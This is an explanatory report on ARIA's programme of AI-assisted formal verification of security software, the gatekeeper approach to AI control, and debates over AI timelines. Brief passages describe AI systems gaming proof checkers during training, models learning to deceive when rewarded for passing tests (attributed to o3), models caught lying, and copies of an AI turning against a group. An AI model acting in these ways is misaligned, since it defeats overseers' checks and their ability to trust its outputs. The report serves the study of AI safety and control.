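When ARIA opened its call in May 2026, AI models were already finding such weaknesses themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter inviting applications, Ammann (2026) called the method almost mundane. A short script had the model go through the code file by file, looking for flaws and testing whether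 an attacker could exploit them.

Defenders can run the same script, and Ammann thinks they should. But she argues that they have to find every flaw and install the repairs on old systems that can't easily be switched off, while an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defenders' AI has a 95% chance of finding each one. On average it will miss five, and the chance that it misses none is only 0.6%. A proof that the program never writes outside its own memory would rule out every flaw of that kind, including the ones nobody thought to look for.

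ARIA concludes that "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to code running on hardware, fundamentally favours the defender. If engineers can specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, no vulnerabilities are left for an attacker to find. This is true of any component with a complete specification and a correct proof, but the programme has to find out how much of the world's software could have either.

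The move also avoids the hardest objections to the first thesis, which were about modelling viruses, people and power grids. A program is already a formal object, and the rules of its language define what each instruction does, so nobody has to measure anything before starting a proof. Experts therefore already believed that software could be verified, which is why Dalrymple had once ruled it out as a demonstration. They doubted that anyone could verify large systems quickly and cheaply, and the new projects test whether that can be done.

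### What people had proved without AI

ARIA's main precedent is HACMS, the DARPA programme Fisher started. Between 2012 and 2017, its teams built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

One of the verified components was the seL4 microkernel, which keeps the programs on a computer apart so that an attacker who takes over an unimportant one, such as a map display, can't use it to reach the flight controls. The original seL4 project took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that pace, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a compiler proven to translate C programs correctly, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

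The work doesn't end with the first proof, either. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends and maintains the seL4 proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had completed the security proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit design of Arm processors. It did so in three stages:

| Announced | What Proofcraft proved about seL4 on AArch64 |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Functional correctness: the code does what its specification requires |
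| April 2025 | Integrity: a program can't change data without permission |
| August 2026 | Confidentiality: a program can't learn information without permission |

The first and last announcements were more than two years apart, even though researchers had originally verified the kernel in 2009. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. If AI can write first proofs but can't keep them valid as hardware and software change, it will solve only the smaller part of the cost problem.

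### How well AI writes verified code

"Vericoding" means giving an AI a formal specification and asking for a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025), which ARIA cites, collected 12,504 specifications and tested off-the-shelf language models on them. Success rates ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, the figures Tegmark quoted in his 2025 talk. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny leaves many small steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean author usually has to supply more of them.

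These rates were already useful in 2025, because a checker rejects the failures and the AI can try again. They are less informative about whole systems. If a program had 50 parts and the AI had an independent 82% chance of succeeding with each, it would get all 50 right at the first attempt about once in 20,000 tries. Retrying the failed parts helps a lot, but somebody still has to divide the program so that the 50 proofs fit together. The benchmark also supplied a specification for every task, and writing one is often the difficult part for a real system.

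A project from early 2026 went further. Ammann describes how the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer. The team then proved that

for every file x: decompress(compress(x)) = x

Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible files. But a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover files the compressor never produced, which are what an attacker would send. Security would need further theorems, such as one showing that no input can make the program crash or run forever.

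By November 2026, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaProof Code agents produced machine-checked proofs about the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal, as reported in Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). The proofs establish that the code has the security properties the team specified. They cover the implementation, where many real flaws arise, rather than only an idealised description of the encryption method. DeepMind also published the proofs and related files for others to inspect. Two years earlier, its AlphaProof system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean.

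The Signal result is the best evidence so far for ARIA's hypothesis that AI can make this kind of assurance practical. It is also slightly awkward for ARIA, because the correctness of cryptographic libraries and protocols is first on Ammann's list of possible applications, and a company produced this result ten weeks after ARIA's own teams were due to start. DeepMind had good reasons to choose a famous app whose security properties cryptographers had already studied closely. A company has less reason to verify a water plant's remote-access software, so ARIA's money is more likely to make a difference there.

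### A new target every eight weeks

In its £20 million call, ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" that build and verify software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. One independent "red team" would attack everything they built, for £2 million to £3 million. All of them work to the same eight-week cycle:

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a declared specification, under a stated threat model (an account of what an attacker can do). The red team can watch everything. |
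| 7 | The red team tries to break each component and reports every attempt, with the means to reproduce any that succeed. |
| 8 | The blue teams study the reports and agree their next targets with ARIA. |

The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026, and the last must finish by the end of November 2027. That is 65 weeks, enough for at most eight cycles, or slightly fewer if ARIA takes its planned breaks for workshops and final reports.

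ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people. At the pace of the seL4 project, four people would verify about 160 lines of code in six weeks. They would have to work almost 60 times faster to verify something the size of seL4 in one cycle. The budget indicates that ARIA expects that speed to come from computing. Teams may spend up to £200,000 on it per cycle on average, or £1.6 million over eight cycles, about half of a typical award.

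Applicants had to define their first target precisely but only sketch the later ones. In the original programme, Dalrymple had fixed milestones up to two years ahead. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they will grow by about 40% during each cycle and about 18-fold over the 65 weeks. A target that is hard for a team in its first cycle could therefore be easy by its last. Ammann now has to forecast AI capabilities two months ahead, which is much easier than the forecast Dalrymple got wrong.

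Short cycles favour small targets, which ARIA tries to counter by asking for targets that build on one another. Its example for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely, begins with the code that reads incoming data and checks who is logging in. Later stages would add the code that runs several channels over one connection, and eventually a complete SSH server that could replace the one administrators use now. This should work well as long as teams continue to the later stages instead of switching to an easier target elsewhere.

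ARIA gave six examples of what it wanted:

| Example target | What the proof would show | What the proof would take for granted or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The software that manages access to a private network built on WireGuard | Only authorised devices can find and reach what the access policy permits, even after someone's access ends | The encrypted connection itself, and whether each device's identity is genuine |
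| An SSH server's defences | No incoming data can corrupt memory or open a session without a valid login | The cryptographic components and the operating system |
| A server for TLS 1.3, which secures web connections | An attacker can't force weaker encryption or pass off a failed login as a successful one | The cryptographic components, the hardware and side channels |
| Output checks for an AI model | Every output goes through every check before release | Whether the checks themselves are any good |
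| A proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | The software that searches for proofs |
| A container for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files it has permission to use | Whether the agent uses them well |

The output checks come closest to Dalrymple's gatekeeper. In his design, a proof had to show that the AI's actions would probably not harm anyone. Here the proof shows only that the AI can't bypass the checks, and people still have to decide what the checks should allow. That is a much smaller claim, though it would be useful with any AI model and any set of checks.

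ARIA funded eight projects, more than it had planned, and describes them as ranging from "containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices". They share £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. ARIA calls them research projects, while the red team has a service contract, so all eight are probably blue teams. In the call, ARIA had told prospective attackers to expect three to five blue teams. With eight systems to break in the same week, the red team will need more people than ARIA first planned for, or it will have to test each system less thoroughly.

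In October 2026 ARIA's programme page described the aims of these projects but no results, which is unsurprising because a cycle that began on 1 September would end on 27 October. The first broad evidence should come after the third cycle, in mid-February 2027 at the earliest, when ARIA plans a workshop to review progress.

ARIA is also still recruiting. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*, a second round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA expected to fund a small number of projects in that round and kept the option of funding none. A team that started in early January 2027 would have time for five full cycles.

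### What verified software leaves exposed

ARIA sets several kinds of attack aside from the start. Verified code doesn't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into handing over a password (social engineering) or tampers with a component before the buyer installs it (supply-chain compromise). It doesn't help if an administrator sets the system up wrongly, and it doesn't stop physical side channels, in which secrets leak through, say, a chip's power use.

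ARIA cites an estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, and it attributes 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to those that don't rely on phishing, social engineering or supply chains. Even if every program were perfect, the other 60–70% would remain, and some attackers would switch methods. ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining routes, and that each successful attack would cost more to carry out. That seems right, but ARIA's valuation of a solution at a trillion pounds a year is for solving all of pure cyber everywhere, and eight small teams can secure only a tiny part of it.

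Within pure cyber, the specification may omit something important or the threat model may miss a real route of attack, so the red team sees the blue teams' work in progress. It has little reason to hunt for ordinary programming errors that a proof has already excluded, and can look instead for gaps in what the blue teams chose to prove. One week is still a short test compared with the 27 years of expert attention that the OpenBSD flaw survived before an AI found it, so surviving week seven justifies only modest confidence in a component.

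Attackers can also exploit flaws in the layers beneath source code that has been proved correct. A compiler may turn that code into a vulnerable program, and a processor may not behave as the compiler's developers assumed. ARIA would like to extend proofs through these layers to the chip design, since each verified layer removes a place to attack. It can't yet do this routinely, partly because manufacturers often describe processor behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two companies can read an ambiguous passage differently.

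The proof checker is another possible weak point. When developers train an AI by rewarding it for proofs that a checker accepts, the AI may learn to exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a proof. A small checker is easier to inspect, but it can still have bugs. Researchers have built a verified checker for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a fairly simple logic. When ARIA published its call, nobody had built a verified checker for Lean, which has a richer logic, that was fast enough for practical work.

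Perhaps the most serious doubt about the new direction concerns adoption. Ammann admits that formal methods "have never quite made the jump" to widespread practical use and remain a tool for specialists, which she attributes mainly to their cost. Cheaper proofs would help, but operators may still keep old software because it works and replacing it means stopping the plant. ARIA therefore prefers components that can be added to an existing system without redesigning it, and it introduces teams to infrastructure operators who might use those components.

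ARIA's terms also encourage adoption. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code openly. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs in any case, so outsiders can check what each proof covers. These terms make good work less likely to go unused, but they can't force potential users, such as power companies, to install it.

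### What is still long-horizon

The long-term work is now mostly in tooling, where Ammann still makes what she calls "long-horizon technical bets". The largest is the common modelling language. Most existing languages assume that a system has a limited number of possible states, or that its behaviour is either fixed or random. Ammann wants one that makes neither assumption.

She requires only that the set of possible states be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces covers the whole set, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the number line. This allows for continuous quantities such as voltage, and even for some sets with infinitely many dimensions, such as all the probability distributions over a battery's charge. She is betting that category theory can provide a common framework for all this, because circuits, programs and many scientific models are all, mathematically,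 diagrams of objects related by rules.

The other large bet is the proof database. Besides logical proofs, it would store neural certificates, such as the learned danger scores for a controller, with the world models they apply to. When a certificate failed, the database would keep the counterexample so the next AI to search could learn from it. Ammann also wants the checker to run close to the AI that generates the proofs, because thousands of agents would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for it.

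The cybersecurity teams can work with existing proof tools without waiting for any of this, and ARIA asks what are the most ambitious systems they can verify now. Using existing tools removes a serious weakness of the original plan, which gave the application teams only three or four months with the finished software. If the language is late, work on a verified SSH server can still go ahead.

This independence also means that the new projects test little of the long-horizon work. Ammann distinguishes between scale, which is how close verified systems come to real deployment, and scope, which is how many kinds of system people can model. A verified SSH server would be a large advance in scale but would provide almost no evidence about scope, because the proof doesn't involve weather, physics or the choices of electricity traders.

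Ammann plans to start with ordinary software, then verify programs that run at the same time and interact, then code together with the chip it runs on, and eventually the control systems used in energy and transport. Each stage adds something that earlier proofs didn't need to cover. A cybersecurity project could prove that no outsider can send the hospital battery's controller a false command over the internet. Proving that the battery will hold enough charge when the power fails would still require a model of how that charge rises and falls.

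## Whether the bet could pay off in time

When Dalrymple first wrote down his plan in 2022, as the Open Agency Architecture, he thought it would take five to ten years, which meant 2032 at the latest. He recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, that many people found this absurdly short. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, expected it to take 30 to 60 years. In the model in Dalrymple's first thesis, the whole route would end in 2037 at the earliest. Both 2032 and 2037 were late for anyone who expected superhuman AI in the 2020s.

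### Verdicts before the change of course

Bengio joined because he thought current techniques could not guarantee that AI systems would behave safely, according to AI & ML News' *AI “godfather” Yoshua Bengio has joined a UK project*. His doubts about the alternatives do not show whether ARIA's method would be ready in time. He was also not an independent judge, because his own research agenda aimed at the same kind of assurance.

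Simeon Campos of SaferAI posted the first thesis on LessWrong in early 2024 under the name simeon_c. He saw the plan as the most credible alternative to scaling up transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. He doubted that anyone could make transformers safe, because researchers had never fully explained how a large one works, had no reliable defence against prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and had no theory of how transformers behave in unfamiliar situations.

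One of those doubts has held up well. Two years later, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still listed robustness against deliberate attacks as unsolved. But Dalrymple wanted to put transformers behind a gatekeeper as an alternative to trusting them, so his plan still depended on their progress.

Supporters could also point out that few people worked on the approach. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, were working on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting existing models until they behave better. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figure is rough. Still, one more researcher probably adds less to a field that large than to one as small as ARIA's.

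The two approaches would also tend to fail for different reasons. According to Arb Research's summary, iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. The gatekeeper approach needs neither assumption, because it treats the AI as untrustworthy from the start, but it requires people to describe the relevant part of the world formally. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on this kind of diversity to argue for an "anytime" portfolio, one that offers the best available protection whenever dangerous AI arrives. She argued that Guaranteed Safe AI deserved serious investment but did not predict that it would succeed.

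Critics objected mostly to the timing. Dickson warned that if formal verification could work only with the help of a superintelligent AI, it would come "too late". A commenter under Ammann's post thought much of the plan would be useless on short timelines for the same reason, but wanted to keep the part about securing software, where AI could help soon. The comment dates from early 2025, months before ARIA reached a similar conclusion.

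Another commenter replied that better software security would be welcome but wasn't really an AI safety agenda. Arb Research makes the same distinction and leaves security and resilience out of its review. The reply was that a company might build a powerful, well-behaved model and then lose a copy to a hostile state, which could use it for other purposes. This seems a good enough reason to count security as part of AI safety, although the programme's new work is then less neglected, because many people outside AI safety already want secure software.

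Hatfield-Dodds wanted researchers to use formal tools to complement current practice, and did not believe stronger claims about them. His objection was about feasibility, but it also matters for timing. A tool that improves on what companies already do can be useful within months, but a replacement for their whole way of deploying AI has to be nearly complete before anyone benefits.

### The odds of finishing in time

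A simple illustration shows how much depends on the date. Suppose that each year there is the same chance *h* that the decisive period arrives, after which new safety research can no longer help. Research that needs *T* years is then in time with probability

(1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance *h* | 3 years of research | 5 years | 10 years | 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 51% |
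| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 25% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 6% | 2% |

The programme started in mid-2024, so thirteen years would take it to about 2037. At a yearly chance of 25%, Dalrymple's original route would almost certainly have been too slow, while a three-year project would have had a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

A project with low odds can still be a good bet if success would be valuable enough. For the same cost, a ten-year project has to be worth about twice as much as a three-year one to be as good a bet when *h* is 10%, and about 7.5 times as much when *h* is 25%. A method that made superhuman AI safe to use might well be worth 7.5 times as much as a better way of monitoring today's chatbots. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly recommends that funders weight the probability of each timeline by how much their efforts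 could achieve if it came true.

The formula also gives research no value until it is complete. Suppose that a ten-year programme produces tools after three years that are worth a tenth of the final result. At a yearly chance of 25%, the programme's expected value rises from about 5.6% of the final result's value to 9.3%. The early tools contribute almost as much as the final result because they are much more likely to arrive in time. This is a good argument for ARIA's decision to bring forward what it could.

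Nobody knows *h*, and informed opinion about it is unstable. Wiblin (2026) recounts that forecast timelines to transformative AI became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the second half of the year were even longer than before those models appeared. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award while many forecasts were lengthening. METR's later measurements favour Dalrymple's reading of the trend. But raising *h* from 10% to 25% cuts a ten-year project's chances from 35% to 6%, and a funder can't redesign a programme each time opinion changes.

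### Handing unfinished research to AI

The calculation assumes that *T* is fixed, but AI might do much of the research itself. Vladimir Nesov made this argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong post from April 2025. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could be used to prompt future AIs to work on it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to work on. Ideas that human researchers alone would need decades to make practical could therefore be worth pursuing.

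Nesov was writing mainly about abstract work on the nature of agents and decisions, but the argument fits ARIA's theory teams fairly well. An AI system could start from their shared definition of the modelling language, which Dalrymple said would run to hundreds of pages, and use it to separate the questions the mathematicians had settled from those still open.

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that somebody would have to set the AI agents to work on the agenda, so researchers needed to win the respect of the people who run AI companies. The commenter johnswentworth disagreed, and argued that anyone can prompt a publicly available model. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it, and Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models once these became too useful for cyberwarfare. If companies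 restricted access in these ways, a government agency would be better placed than an independent mathematician to get it, but ARIA gave up its own machine-learning organisation and now depends on what companies will sell.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by "probably a factor of 10". The simple formula gives the same reduction for a ten-year project when *h* is about 21%, though he did not derive his figure this way. His main concern was that deep theory takes researchers' time away from monitoring existing models and from policy. He also suspected that theorists found the argument attractive because it justified work they were already doing. That may be true of some of them, but their motives don't show that the argument is wrong.

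If AI will soon make some work much easier, there is also a case for waiting to do it. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares AI research to space travel, where a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025. Jurkovic similarly advised researchers to put off projects that need a lot of engineering. On this reasoning, ARIA was right to cancel two years of retraining models and keep the theoretical work. The cybersecurity projects are engineering too, but there is good reason not to delay them, because attackers are already using AI.

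Faster research helps only if the danger doesn't speed up just as much. If the decisive period has a 25% chance of arriving each year, cutting a ten-year project to five years raises its odds of finishing in time from 6% to 24%. But if the same progress in AI also makes the decisive period arrive at twice the rate, the yearly chance rises to about 44%, and the odds of finishing within five years fall back to 6%. Teixeira made the same point, that safety research has to gain on capabilities and finishing sooner isn't enough. Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI does all the work on alignment, it still matters how much time it has.

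### The part that people have to check

Whether the programme can narrow the gap with AI capabilities depends on how much of its work AI can take over. Searching for proofs is the easy part to automate. In early 2025, Ammann cited a rise in AI scores from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and AI has since become far better at such work.

World models are harder, as Dickson had said. Ammann agreed that people would have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than ever before, and she expected AI assistants to make this possible. But she did not want to automate the whole task, because an AI that wrote the model unsupervised could introduce its own mistakes or aims, and every later proof would rely on them.

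This leaves a human step that does not speed up with the rest. Suppose people spend three years of a ten-year project auditing models and specifications, and AI does the other seven years' work ten times faster. The project then takes 3.7 years and, at a yearly chance of 25%, has a 34% chance of finishing in time. If the auditing takes six years, the project takes 6.4 years and the chance falls to 16%. Further progress in proof search could not bring the second project below six years.

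In the July 2026 interview, Dalrymple said the auditing might need "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists, who would use AI assistance to check formal versions of everything science knows about how the Earth works. Even 10,000 scientists at £50,000 each would cost £500 million a year, more than eight times the programme's entire budget. A model of one power grid would need far fewer people, so this is a much stronger objection to a universal gatekeeper than to particular applications.

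AI could do more of the auditing if people trusted it more. That would shorten the wait but weaken the reason for the project, which is to get useful work from an AI that nobody has to trust. More people working in parallel would help without this drawback, but they would first have to learn the modelling language, which ARIA has not yet finished.

### How Dalrymple came to worry less about AI

Dalrymple's view of how trustworthy AI is has changed more than once. In the January 2026 dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he told an interviewer who writes as Vals that in 2012 he had not been worried about AI at all, because he expected highly intelligent machines to arrive at good values by themselves. DeepMind's Go-playing programs changed his mind. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had learned from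 people, which suggested to him that an AI could become dangerously capable without picking up any human values.

From GPT-2 onwards, he asked new language models questions to test whether they were becoming wise. He was disappointed until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to be heading in the right direction. He thinks models learn what goodness is from the huge body of human writing they train on, and that further training strengthens this if a thoughtful judge, such as another AI with a written set of principles, gives the rewards. He also thinks that rewarding a model merely for passing tests can teach it to deceive, and that this happened to OpenAI's o3.

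By January 2026 he had come to expect powerful AI sooner, but he also thought it much more likely to mean well. He warned in a newspaper interview that month that the world might not have time to prepare for advanced AI, and predicted that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development by late 2026, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). METR's measurements have confirmed that forecast for tasks with checkable answers. In the same month, he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no more progress, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. By July his estimate was below 5%.

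His evidence for this is hard for others to weigh because it comes largely from long conversations with the models. In July he said, "I can't even transfer the evidence." Vals objected that many users had caught even the best of these models lying, but this assumes a stronger claim than Dalrymple made. He thought current models were on a path towards good values, not that they already had them. Still, a public agency could hardly redirect money based on impressions it can't check, and the reasons ARIA gave in November 2025 for changing course were about capabilities.

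He also gave up on the international agreement, for reasons he explained in interviews but that do not appear in ARIA's documents. In 2023 he had argued for international governance at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By January 2026 he saw little hope in it, because governments had lost interest, and freely downloadable models and China's growing chip industry made powerful AI impossible to contain. In July he singled out China's attempt to make chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, saying that even the possibility of success "completely ruins game theory".

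Dalrymple added that some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down, a situation his first thesis called Deadlock. Good news about alignment makes this worse, because players in that model are unlikely to wait for a safe route if they see little risk of an accident. A developer who shared his new optimism would have little reason to accept the restraint Dalrymple once hoped for.

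He still thinks the gatekeeper could work technically. He estimates that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks where an AI could prove that its answer is the only correct one. He also believes America and China could agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, since both could keep racing under such a deal.

### What the tools are for now

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that his plan now seemed "too late", because preventing anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence would have required the method to be ready already. He said the research itself was on schedule. The theory teams' definition was still due in September, and programmers had begun work on the proof database, called Kolm. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, but outsiders had nothing to try when he spoke.

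The tools are therefore now meant to help well-meaning AI systems work together. Dalrymple expects there to be many such systems and some rogue ones, and wants the well-meaning ones to defend everyone else. They could cooperate much more closely if they could prove things to one another, for example that a piece of software does only what its author says. He argued that if 20 AIs work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the group on any day, a majority will never do so.

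That is right if the AIs fail independently. If all 20 share a flaw that makes them turn together, the chance of it happening within a year is 31%. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised this concern about many copies of the same model. Dalrymple thought that giving the copies different instructions would probably be enough, and that using models from different companies would add protection. Machine-checked proofs would also help, because a checker rejects a bad proof however many AIs approve it.

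Others in the field are less confident than Dalrymple that AI will be aligned. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a lot to break down once they were. He has written that strong political will and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, which is about what Dalrymple thought the risk would be if alignment research stopped. Windows on Theory takes a middle position, that models are becoming better aligned but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

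Some optimists doubt that ARIA's research is needed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research when current methods looked good enough. If he is right, companies are already solving the problem that the gatekeeper is meant to address. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard society accepts for nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation. A regulator who demanded that level of safety would need a way to measure it, and quantitative guarantees would be one of the few options.

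Even on Dalrymple's hopeful view, the first useful tools could come too late. He said in July 2026 that AI capable of transforming the world on a catastrophic scale was still at least a year away. That allows for it to arrive as early as the middle of 2027, several months before he expects the tools.
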